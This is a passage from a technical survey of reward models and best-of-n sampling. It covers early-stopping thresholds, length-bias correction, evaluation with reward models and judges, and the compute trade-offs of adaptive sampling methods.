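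The proportions in the data therefore matter. Discarding half of the "neither" cases to balance the dataset raises every score by log 2, or about 0.69, and gives some unacceptable answers positive scores. Labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, could choose "Neither response is valid", but those cases were removed before training.

Rho and Lee use the score to stop sampling early:

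1. Sample a small batch of answers and score them.
2. Compare the best answer so far with a threshold.
3. If it passes, return it and stop.
4. If not, sample another batch, until the budget runs out.
5. Then return the best answer, or return none and hand the request to a person.

A threshold of zero stops as early as possible, but it becomes less safe with more samples because each bad answer is another chance for the reward model to make a mistake. If every answer to a hard prompt is bad and 5 percent of them get a positive score by mistake, one sample produces a false acceptance 5 percent of the time, and the best of 32 does so 81 percent of the time.

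To counter this, the cautious version raises the threshold with the number of samples N. Let $F(r)$ be the share of answers to hard prompts that score at most $r$. The threshold $\tau_N$ satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

In the example, $F(0)$ is 0.95. For N = 32, the threshold is at the $0.95^{1/32}$ quantile, so only the top 0.16 percent of bad answers pass, and the chance that the best of 32 passes is again 5 percent. This 5 percent risk applies to each check separately, so repeated checks raise the total. Under the same assumptions, the total risk is about 7 percent when checking after 16 and again after 32 answers, and about 10 percent when checking after every 8.

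The experiment was small and used no human judges. A generator with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and an answer counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier found it more positive than not. The classifier's scores, with random noise added, also produced the simulated choices for training. With a budget of 32 answers, the paper reports these counts over 2,000 cases:

| | Best-of-32, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, raised thresholds |
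|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and accepted | 1,539 | 1,510 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable but accepted | 210 | 225 | 63 |
| Acceptable but rejected | 74 | 73 | 548 |
| Unacceptable and rejected | 177 | 192 | 336 |

The raised thresholds cut false acceptances by 70 percent. Rho and Lee call the loss negligible because the average sentiment score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466, but the system also rejected about a third of the acceptable answers. The batches did not improve reliability, as the middle column has slightly more false acceptances than best-of-32. They did save time, cutting the average from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds with a threshold of zero. Ordinary best-of-32 with a higher threshold might have been just as reliable, but Rho and Lee didn't test this. It is also unknown whether real judges would reject answers consistently enough to train such a model, although the discarded "neither" labels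 would be a good place to start looking.

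## Using reward models to evaluate language models, 2024 to 2026

A reward model can compare two systems by scoring their answers. This makes evaluation less expensive because scoring needs no new human labels. But any bias in the reward model, such as scoring long answers too highly, then affects the ranking of every system.

### From scores to a win rate

1. Choose prompts that resemble the intended use, and have both systems answer all of them.
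2. Score every answer with the same reward model.
3. On each prompt, give a system 1 point if its answer scores higher, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. Average the points over the prompts to get the win rate.

A softer version replaces the points with the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, so a narrow lead counts as little more than half a win. Any offset shared by the answers to a prompt cancels in both versions. Here are invented scores for two systems:

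| | System A | System B | A's lead | Chance that a judge prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Prompt 2 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Prompt 3 | 1.0 | 7.0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.3 | −0.8 | 57% |

System A wins two of the three prompts and also wins by the softer measure, but system B has the higher mean score because the gap on prompt 3 outweighs the other two. A 6-point lead already makes the judge's choice almost certain, so a 12-point lead would hardly change the win rate but would double the effect on the mean. The win rate has the opposite weakness because it ignores how bad a loss is. If A's third answer were dangerous, the mean would be the better warning, so it is worth reading the answers with the largest gaps.

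With N prompts and a standard deviation $s$ of the per-prompt results, an approximate 95 percent interval is the win rate plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{N}$. A win rate of 55 percent on 805 prompts, without ties, has an interval from 51.6 to 58.4 percent. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 9,500 prompts. The interval accounts only for random variation in which prompts were sampled. If the reward model overrates long answers, adding prompts narrows the interval but doesn't remove that bias.

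### Correcting for length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, measured the correlation between score and length for 33 public reward models on RewardBench. Its average size was 0.29. Their correction treats a score as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on the answer's length $\ell$:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

To estimate the bonus at a length $\ell$, they take the scored answers closest to $\ell$ in length, for example the nearest third. They fit a straight line to those scores, giving more weight to closer lengths, and use the line's value at $\ell$ as the estimate. Repeating this at every length gives a smooth curve, and further rounds of fitting reduce the influence of outliers. The corrected score is the original score minus the curve's value at the answer's length.

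Suppose an answer of 400 characters scores 2.0 and one of 1,600 characters scores 2.6. If the curve's value is 1.1 at the shorter length and 2.2 at the longer, subtracting these values gives corrected scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The method needs no labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

On RewardBench, the best version of the correction raised the average result of the 33 reward models by 3.11 points. It subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character from each reward score before applying the regression. The regression alone raised the average by about 2.9 points. This is the safer figure, because a local linear fit should absorb any linear penalty applied beforehand. A few reward models got worse, by about a point at most. Correcting for headings, lists and bold text in the same way raised the average by 1.86 points.

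All this assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. That is not true of RewardBench, where the shorter answer is the better one 60 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues got the largest gain by subtracting 1.4 times the fitted curve, which makes the scores favour short answers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the benchmark's bias toward shorter answers.

On other tasks, correcting scores for length can remove real differences in quality. When people ask for a full proof or a detailed travel plan, many short answers are poor because they leave things out. Long answers can also be worse than short ones. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the average score of mathematical solutions fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for those that hit the length limit, but accuracy also fell, from 0.92 to 0.14. Removing that trend from the scores would have erased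 most of what they got right. The scorer was a reinforcement learning critic, not a preference-trained reward model, but the same problem applies to both.

### Ranking 184 language models

The more direct test of evaluation used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with stored answers from 184 language models. Huang and colleagues took eight of the ten leading reward models of August 2024, leaving out the two that had no severe length bias. They used each reward model to rank the language models by their average Bradley-Terry probability of beating a version of GPT-4. Then they compared each ranking with those from AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and a regression to control for length, and Chatbot Arena, which uses people's votes.

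The correction brought the reward models' rankings closer to those of both AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena. The best rank correlations after the correction were 0.975 with AlpacaEval 2, 0.975 with an earlier version of Chatbot Arena, and 0.951 with a later version (1 would mean identical order). It also made the rankings harder to manipulate by asking a language model for more detailed or briefer answers.

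Agreement with Chatbot Arena is the better evidence, because AlpacaEval 2 already corrects for length. But these are the best results among eight reward models, and the language models differed widely in strength. A correlation of 0.95 over such a range shows that a reward model can sort weak systems from strong ones, but it is little evidence that the model can compare two nearly equal systems, which is the comparison developers usually care about.

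### Newer reward models have different biases

The reward models of 2024 mostly favoured long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on school mathematics problems, comparing concise and padded versions of correct answers. The old DeBERTa model rewarded padding, but several newer models penalised it so strongly that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. A fixed penalty for length would make these newer models worse.

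The regression can in principle handle a bias in either direction, but reducing the correlation between score and length across all answers can still leave a length bias among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, applied the regression to the same five reward models and used the corrected scores for best-of-n. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two, and accuracy on mathematics dropped by 3.6 points for one.

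A plausible cause is the free offset of each prompt. For example, answers to one prompt might all be about 200 characters long and score around 1, while answers to another are about 2,000 characters long and score around 5. Even if length makes no difference within either prompt, a curve fitted to all the answers rises by 4 points over 1,800 characters. The correction then subtracts about 0.2 points for every extra 100 characters, which introduces a bias against longer answers. Fitting the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt against their difference in length would avoid this. Huang and colleagues did that when they corrected GPT-4's pairwise verdicts, but not for reward models.

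Fein and colleagues instead correct the reward model's internal vectors. They subtract the average vector for concise answers from the average for padded ones, and remove the resulting direction from every vector before the last layer computes the score. In best-of-64, this cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. The same two researchers lead both papers, so an outside comparison with the regression would be useful. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a small model learns the curve while the reward model is being trained.

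Features other than length can also distort a ranking. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the accuracy of Fein and colleagues' five reward models fell by an average of 22.6 percent. A system that admits doubt would therefore lose ground to one that hides it. Scores also rose or fell with how closely an answer matched the writing style of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value. A system that writes in a favoured style would have a small advantage on every prompt, and correcting for length would not remove it.

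Suppressing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter generator by reinforcement learning, with and without a length penalty on the reward. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but the generator's answers expressed more confidence and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot always show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. They recommend selecting or training with the corrected score, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers.

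### Guiding and grading with the same reward model

As explained for best-of-n, a reward model's scores can't show that a system's answers improved if the same reward model guided the system. Using a second reward model as the judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.

In the simple case from the section on overoptimisation, quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance. Best-of-n returns an answer that scores 2 points above average, of which 1 point is real quality and 1 point is lucky error. If the judge's errors were independent of the guide's, the measured gain would average 1 point, which is correct. It would average 1.5 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 2 points if they were identical.

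Reward models can share errors because they were trained from the same base model, on the same preference pairs, or on labels from the same language model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) measures how similarly pairs of reward models rank the same answers. High similarity can be a sign of shared errors, but two reward models may also agree because both are right, so labelled answers are needed to tell whether they make the same mistakes.

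An independent check needs some source of truth outside the reward models: known solutions, program tests, or people who don't know which system wrote which answer. The prompts should also be new, because tuning β or n on the test prompts overstates the gain. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning, treats one reward model's scores as true quality, then repeats the experiment with a different reward model in that role and again with a GPT judge. The trends were similar. Repeating an experiment with different judges is good practice when human labels are too expensive, but it can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

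*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a small check of language-model judges against human labels. One author labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The judge of factual support agreed with the human on 80.0 percent of pairs, and the judge of relevance on 77.8 percent. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for factual support but only 0.23 for relevance, where chance alone would have produced about 71 percent agreement. With so few pairs and a single labeller, each agreement figure has a margin of error of more than ten points either way, so the check could identify a useless judge but could not detect a slight bias. A judge from another company also confirmed the system's improvement on 12 tasks.

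### Reward models or generative judges?

Reward models take less compute than generative judges, the usual alternative. Each score takes one pass over the text, whereas a judge that explains its verdict has to generate the explanation token by token. Reward models also need fewer calls than judges that compare systems in pairs. Scoring 184 systems on 805 prompts takes about 148,000 calls, after which any two systems can be compared without further calls. A judge that compared every pair of systems in both orders would need 27 million. Comparing each system with only one baseline would reduce this to about 300,000.

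A reward model also gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding, whereas generative judges usually sample their verdicts. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents that operate computers, reran the same judge on the same input at a temperature of 0.7, and 6 to 9 percent of the verdicts changed. Average accuracy stayed stable, so these changes matter less for ranking systems over many prompts than for choosing one answer. However, a reward model that overrates an answer will overrate it on every run.

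Neither reward models nor language-model judges are always more accurate. On RewardBench 2, a Gemini judge narrowly led the best reward models in June 2025, and Skywork-Reward-V2 overtook it a month later. A judge can follow new instructions, such as a grading scheme for one task, which an ordinary reward model can't. But instructions don't guarantee impartiality. A well-known judging prompt reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, and GPT-4's verdicts in AlpacaEval 2 still had to be corrected for length.

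More computation improves judges only a little. In *OSReward*, longer reasoning improved weak judges by a few points and the best ones hardly at all. The best judges also tended to fail on the same cases, so a majority vote of three gained only about a point over the best single judge, at several times the cost. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound result from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing pairs. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the sound result has to beat every rival. A judge that is right in 90 percent of pairwise comparisons would pick the sound result over five rivals only 59 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

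For a large comparison, it is sensible to score every output with a reward model, then send a random sample, plus the closest and most lopsided cases, to people and to a judge from another model family. Only the random sample can be used to estimate the reward model's error rate.

### Evaluating models before fine-tuning

A model that has only been pretrained often continues a question instead of answering it, so its benchmark score may understate what it can do. In *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues propose measuring such models with reward-guided decoding, using the method described earlier that rewrites the end of an answer 12 times. They divide score differences by the standard deviation of the first four answers' scores and set β to 3.5, so a revision that scores one standard deviation worse replaces the current answer about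 3 percent of the time.

The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on three tests of mathematics, science and programming, and the score on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Pretrained model | Correct, ordinary decoding | Correct, guided | AlpacaEval, ordinary decoding | AlpacaEval, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 16.8 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 55.7 | 8.6 | 21.0 |
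| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.4 | 63.2 | 8.8 | 44.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 32.9 | 53.8 | 14.6 | 28.2 |

Guidance helped every model. It didn't change the models' ranking on the tests with known answers, but on AlpacaEval it moved Qwen3 from well behind Olmo to well ahead. Wang and colleagues also compared four of these models (all but Qwen3) and the larger Qwen2.5-14B with their fine-tuned counterparts on 1,000 questions. Guidance raised the average correlation between which questions a pretrained model and its counterpart got right from 0.256 to 0.385, so it made the pretrained models behave somewhat more like the fine-tuned ones.

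Better formatting explains only part of the gain. On competition mathematics, the share of Llama-3-8B's outputs with a final answer in the required box rose from 3.2 to 28.5 percent, but accuracy rose only from 1.6 to 4.2 percent. Most of the newly formatted answers were wrong, which suggests that the model had little mathematical ability beyond what it showed under ordinary decoding.

The larger difficulty is that the result also depends on the reward model. The headline figures come from the smallest of four, and on the programming test HumanEval the choice decides which of two generators looks better:

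| Reward model, parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 47.0 | 51.8 |
| 4 billion | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| 8 billion | 50.0 | 54.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter generator leads by 6 points with the smallest reward model, but the larger generator leads with each of the others. Some of this variation is chance, because HumanEval has only 164 problems, and results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics were steadier, between 67.0 and 72.4. Still, a guided score depends on the reward model and the sampling budget as well as the generator. Anyone ranking pretrained models this way should repeat the test with reward models from several families and report the range. If one generator leads with all of them, the lead is probably due to the generator.

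## Fitting sampling and scoring to a compute budget, 2024 to 2026

A user with a fixed compute budget can generate more answers, or generate fewer and score them more accurately. The program can also use the budget more efficiently by dropping weak answers early, or by stopping sampling when another answer is unlikely to help.

### What n answers cost

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) counts generating and scoring as separate costs, because methods differ in how many evaluations they need. Best-of-n needs one evaluation per answer, while a method that compares every answer with every other can need about n². If a model uses two operations per parameter for each token, as in the estimates for token-level steering, best-of-n costs about

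$$2n\,(P_g + P_r)(L_x + L_y)$$

operations. Here $P_g$ and $P_r$ are the parameter counts of the generator and the reward model, and $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the lengths of the prompt and the answer in tokens.

Suppose a generator with 8 billion parameters receives a 500-token prompt and generates 500-token answers. Processing the prompt and generating one answer takes 16 trillion operations. Scoring the answer takes another 16 trillion with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, but only 1.2 trillion with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Generating and scoring 16 answers with the large reward model therefore takes 512 trillion operations, enough to generate and score 29 answers with the small one.

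The formula assumes that both models reread the prompt for every answer. A program can instead store the prompt's internal vectors and reuse them, and the exchange rate then depends on which of the two models does so:

| How the models handle the prompt | 16 answers with the large reward model, in trillions of operations | Answers for the same cost with the small one |
|---|---|---|
| Both reread it for every answer | 512 | 29 |
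| The generator reads it once, the reward model rereads it | 392 | 41 |
| Both read it once | 272 | 30 |

The small reward model looks best in the middle row, because the large one wastes the most computation there by reprocessing text. Processing the prompt once and sharing the result across answers saves more when prompts are long. With a 5,000-token document in the prompt, sharing reduces the number of tokens the generator processes for 16 answers from 88,000 to 13,000.

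### Time and memory

As with token-level steering, scoring takes a smaller share of the time than of the operations. The reward model can read all 16 answers in one pass, while the generator needs 500 passes to write 500 tokens, and on each pass the processor must fetch all the weights from memory. On a processor that fetches 3 terabytes per second and performs 400 trillion operations per second, fetching 16 gigabytes of weights 500 times takes 2.7 seconds, while the operations for scoring 16 answers with the large reward model take 0.6 seconds. Switching to the small reward model would save at most about a fifth of the total time, although it nearly halves the number of operations.

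Generating 30 answers instead of 16 adds little delay on an otherwise idle processor, because it has spare arithmetic capacity while the weights load from memory. On a busy server, other requests use that capacity, so the operation count becomes the better guide to the added processing time.

Memory may limit the choice of reward model before time or operations do. At two bytes per number, the weights of the generator and the large reward model take 32 gigabytes, so they don't fit together on a 24-gigabyte card. The generator and the small reward model take about 17 gigabytes, leaving 7 for the stored vectors of every answer in progress. Llama 3 8B stores about 131 kilobytes per token, so there is room for roughly 50 answers of 1,000 tokens each, including the prompt.

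### A larger reward model or more answers?

A rough calculation shows how good the small reward model has to be. Suppose that scores and true quality are both normally distributed among the answers to a prompt, with correlation ρ. The best score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean among 16 answers, and 2.04 among 30. The selected answer's quality is then on average 1.77ρ or 2.04ρ standard deviations above the mean quality. The small reward model, choosing from 30 answers, therefore matches the large one, choosing from 16, only if its correlation with quality is at least 1.77/2.04, or 87 percent, of the large one's. If the small model chooses from 41 answers, 81 percent is enough.

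This calculation favours more accurate scoring over more samples, because nearly doubling n raises the expected best score by only 16 percent. It also overstates the benefit of large n, since it assumes that a higher score always means higher expected quality.

The effect of a weak judge is easier to see with a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, the success rate levels off at the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. For example, if 20 percent of answers are right and the verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, its precision is 18/(18 + 8), or 69 percent. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some answer passes, but an accepted answer is still wrong 31 percent of the time. Halving the rate of false acceptances raises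 the precision to 82 percent.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* finds that the best split of compute between sampling and verifying depends on the budget, the models and the verifier. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studied generative verifiers, which can check one solution several times. As the budget grew, the best number of solutions and the best number of checks per solution both rose, but the number of solutions rose faster. An ordinary reward model gives a solution the same score every time, so its user chooses the model's size instead of the number of checks.

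A stored pool of answers makes it possible to choose among the options without a new run for each. The pool is like the one for choosing a reward model, but with more answers per prompt. The WebGPT formula gives the probability that best-of-n would return each answer. Averaging the answers' quality labels, weighted by these probabilities, estimates the quality of best-of-n for any n up to the pool size.

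Here is an invented case with six stored answers to each of two prompts, two of them right. Two answers with the large reward model cost about as much as four with the small one:

| Prompt and reward model | Answers from lowest score to highest | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, large, n = 2 | wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right | 60% |
| Prompt 1, small, n = 4 | wrong, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right | 73% |
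| Prompt 2, large, n = 2 | wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right | 60% |
| Prompt 2, small, n = 4 | wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong | 33% |

The extra samples help the small reward model on the first prompt. On the second, it gives the highest score to a wrong answer, and extra samples make that answer more likely to appear among the candidates. The large reward model averages 60 percent, compared with 53 percent for the small one.

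Labelling a whole pool of answers is expensive, but best-of-n rarely returns answers from far down the ranking. With a pool of 64, there is a 96 percent chance that best-of-16 will return one of the ten answers the reward model scores highest. It is therefore enough to label those ten for each reward model, plus a few others as a check.

### Dropping weak answers midway

Best-of-n uses little memory at first, when every answer is short, and most at the end. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, use the spare room to begin with many more answers than the processor could finish:

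1. Start a batch so large that it would run out of memory after a few tokens per answer.
2. When memory is nearly full, score every unfinished answer with the reward model.
3. Drop a fixed share of them, those with the lowest scores, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until the remaining answers are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Suppose memory has room for 60,000 tokens and answers are 800 tokens long. Ordinary best-of-n can generate 75 answers at once. Speculative Rejection can start 600, fill the memory at 100 tokens each, and drop half. The remaining 300 reach 200 tokens, then 150 reach 400, and finally 75 reach the full 800. This generates 150,000 tokens in total, compared with 60,000 for best-of-75 and 480,000 for best-of-600, and still takes only 800 steps.

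Scoring becomes a larger share of the compute. If the reward model reprocesses each answer from the first token every time, it processes 240,000 tokens in this example, not counting the prompt. If the two models were the same size, the reward model would use more operations than the generator.

Sun and colleagues report that, for Llama-3-8B with a reward model built on Mistral-7B, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one, with similar latency. Part of this difference may come from software, because they wrote an efficient implementation of their own method but ran best-of-n with a standard library function. The savings were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers left fewer chances to drop any partway through.

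They also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with those of best-of-120, the largest n that fitted on one 80-gigabyte processor. ArmoRM supplied the scores. These are the win rates after a correction for length:

| Generator | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative Rejection, dropping half each time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.9% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.0% | 58.8% |

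A shortcut to best-of-n should not produce a lead as large as 20 points. Selecting on early text may favour something GPT-4 Turbo rates highly, so the middle row is weak evidence that the method imitates best-of-n faithfully.

Rejecting answers before they are finished depends on prefix scores, which ordinary training leaves undetermined. Sun and colleagues found a clear correlation between partial scores at 256 tokens and final scores among 1,000 answers to the same prompt. A cutoff chosen with hindsight would have kept the best answer there and saved about 85 percent of the tokens. This kind of rejection is an easier task than the earlier pairwise tests on half-finished answers, because an answer only needs to stay in the better half of a large group.

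The damage from poor prefix scores is also limited. If the scores carried no information, each round would drop answers at random. The result would be about as good as best-of-n with the surviving answers, 75 in the example, and the extra computation would be wasted. The result would be worse than this only if the scores were misleading, for instance if they penalised careful answers that begin with a clarification.

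*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studied how often a verifier should check reasoning while it is being generated. Checks could generally be less frequent with larger sample budgets, but they had to be more frequent on harder problems.

ST-BoN, described in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses no reward model. The generator starts N answers, continues them until no two are identical, and then adds about 20 more tokens to each. At each of these last steps, ST-BoN summarises how each answer's internal vectors change from layer to layer and records which answer's summary is closest to the others'. It finishes only the answer that was closest most often.

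With ten or more samples, this method cut peak memory for stored vectors by over 90 percent and generation time by about half. Accuracy was similar to full best-of-n, though slightly lower on competition mathematics, where a specialised reward model helped. The method requires access to the generator's internals and relies on the most typical answer being the best. That is reasonable when the generator is usually right, but it makes a rare good answer harder to find.

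### Paying for each draw

Some prompts yield a good answer on the second try, while others still improve after fifty. Economists have a standard model for such decisions, Weitzman's Pandora's box problem. Each box costs $c$ to open and contains a random prize, and the searcher keeps the best prize found. If the distribution of prizes $v$ is known and all boxes are alike, the best rule is to stop once the best prize reaches a threshold $\tau$ with

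$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v - \tau,\, 0)\big] = c$$

At that point, the expected improvement from one more box just pays for opening it.

Because CDF values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected improvement over $\tau$ is $(1-\tau)^2/2$. With a penalty of 0.005 per answer, the threshold is 0.9. One answer in ten passes it, so the search takes ten answers on average and returns one with an average CDF value of 0.95. Best-of-n needs 19 answers for the same average. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) show in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that on this scale, adaptive stopping can never save more than half the answers at equal quality.

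In practice the distribution is unknown and differs between prompts. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate it while sampling. They assume that $e^r$, where $r$ is the score, follows an exponential distribution above its median for the prompt. From this they estimate the prompt's 99th-percentile score κ, and convert every score to an "acceptance rate":

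$$\min\big(1,\ 2\,\sigma(r-\kappa)\big)$$

An answer that scores κ or above gets a rate of 1, one that scores a point lower gets 0.54, and one that scores three points lower gets 0.09. Because κ changes with the prompt, an arbitrary offset in the scores cancels out, but doubling the spread of the scores would change the rates. To allow for errors in the fit, the program uses a high estimate of the threshold, which makes it less likely to stop too soon.

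The tests used four generators, two reward models, and stored pools of 960 answers to each of 200 prompts. For acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the method needed 15 to 35 percent fewer answers than best-of-n. With equal average compute, it won more than 54 percent of comparisons at most of the compute penalties tested. The reward model that guided the method also judged these comparisons.

BEACON, by Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), assumes instead that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. It begins with three answers and updates its estimates after each new one. A precomputed table gives the value of continuing, based on how far the best score lies above the mean and how many more answers it can generate. Sampling stops when that value falls below the penalty set for generating another answer. It therefore ends early after an unusually good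 answer, or when the scores are nearly equal, even if they are all poor.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a limit of 32 answers and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward model, the results were:

| Generator | Average answers with BEACON | Win rate, BEACON | Win rate, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 14.5 | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8 | 33.5% | 36.0% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 4.0 | 92.8% | 94.0% |

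BEACON generated 55 to 88 percent fewer answers but lost a little quality each time, so its savings are not comparable with savings measured at equal quality. The savings also included scoring, which took more compute than generation for the smallest generator, because a 70-billion-parameter reward model uses over 20 times as many operations per token as a 3-billion-parameter generator. Because BEACON sets its penalty for sampling in raw score units, it samples more on prompts where scores are widely spread, whether or not the spread reflects real differences in quality.

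Drawing answers one at a time is slow. In a test on mathematics, BEACON ran 2.3 times as fast when it drew four answers at once, although this raised the average number of answers drawn from 15.8 to 17.2.

AdaBoN, by Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), divides a budget over several prompts in only two rounds of sampling, which limits the delay. In the main tests, the budget was 600 answers for five prompts. The method first drew 90 answers for each prompt and estimated each prompt's score distribution by smoothing the observed scores. It then assigned the remaining 150 one by one to whichever prompt had the largest expected gain. The method assumes a smooth distribution but no particular shape. It adds up raw scores from different prompts, so their spreads need to be comparable.

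A small example from the paper shows why this helps. Each draw has a 95 percent chance of giving a good answer for one prompt and a 5 percent chance for another. Splitting 50 draws equally between them solves 1.72 of the two prompts on average. Drawing 10 times for each, then using the other 30 draws on whichever prompt has no good answer yet, solves 1.87 on average.

In the experiments, AdaBoN typically beat an equal division of the budget in 54 to 62 percent of repeated runs, depending on the generator and reward model, and was competitive with an equal division of a budget 20 percent larger. It has no advantage for a single prompt because, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, it would still use the whole budget and take twice as long as best-of-n.

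### Putting a price on delay

A person waiting for a chatbot cares about seconds as well as operations, and the same batch can take much longer on a busy server. Jacobson and colleagues therefore base the decision to continue on the measured delay of the first batch. Their procedure uses at most two batches:

1. Generate and score a first batch in parallel.
2. Estimate the CDF value $u$ of its best answer, and note how long the batch took.
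3. For each possible size N of a second batch, compare the expected gain with the price of N more answers plus the price of the expected delay.
4. Draw the batch with the largest surplus, or return the best answer so far if no size has one.

The gain has an exact formula. Let $M$ be the highest CDF value among N new answers. As in the derivation for best-of-n, $M$ exceeds $t$ with probability $1-t^N$. Adding up these probabilities over all levels above $u$ gives the expected improvement:

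$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(M-u,\,0)\big] = \int_u^1 (1-t^N)\,dt = (1-u) - \frac{1-u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

For N = 8, this is 0.1 − 0.068, or about 0.03, when $u$ = 0.9, and 0.5 − 0.111, or about 0.39, when $u$ = 0.5. A second batch of eight therefore helps about twelve times as much after a mediocre first batch as after a good one.

Now suppose an answer costs 0.001 and a second of delay costs 0.004, in the same units as the gain. If the delay doesn't depend on the size of the batch, the options at $u$ = 0.9 are:

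| Second batch | Expected gain | Price with a 5-second delay | Price with a 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 answers | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.048 |
| 16 answers | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| 27 answers | 0.066 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| 40 answers | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.080 |

The program draws 27 more answers when the server is fast, because that number gives the largest surplus. When the server is slow, no number of extra answers gives a positive surplus, so the program stops. At $u$ = 0.5, eight more answers would be worth drawing whether the server is fast or slow.

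Estimating $u$ is the hard part, because the best answer in a batch always ranks first, whether or not the batch was lucky. The estimate therefore has to use how far the best score stands above the rest, which requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Jacobson and colleagues divide all scores by a constant that reflects the reward model's usual spread, then start from the same exponential tail as Kalayci and colleagues. A regression trained on other prompts corrects the resulting estimate and predicts a range of plausible values for $u$.

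The range matters because the gain formula is curved. If $u$ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the expected gain from eight answers is the average of 0.104 and 0, or 0.052. Using the average $u$ of 0.9 would give only 0.032, so the program would stop too often.

All the results come from simulation. Jacobson and colleagues used stored scores for 960 answers per prompt, covering 24 combinations of generator, reward model and prompt set, and drew the delays from a probability distribution with a mean of 5 seconds. The next table shows how much of the total cost the method saved at the quality of best-of-40. The cost counts each second of delay as equal to 10 or 100 answers. The last column shows what the method would save if it knew $u$ almost exactly:

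| How delay depends on batch size | Price of a second, in answers | Ignoring the measured delay | Using it | Using it, with $u$ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is free | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| Not at all | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Not at all | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Partly | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
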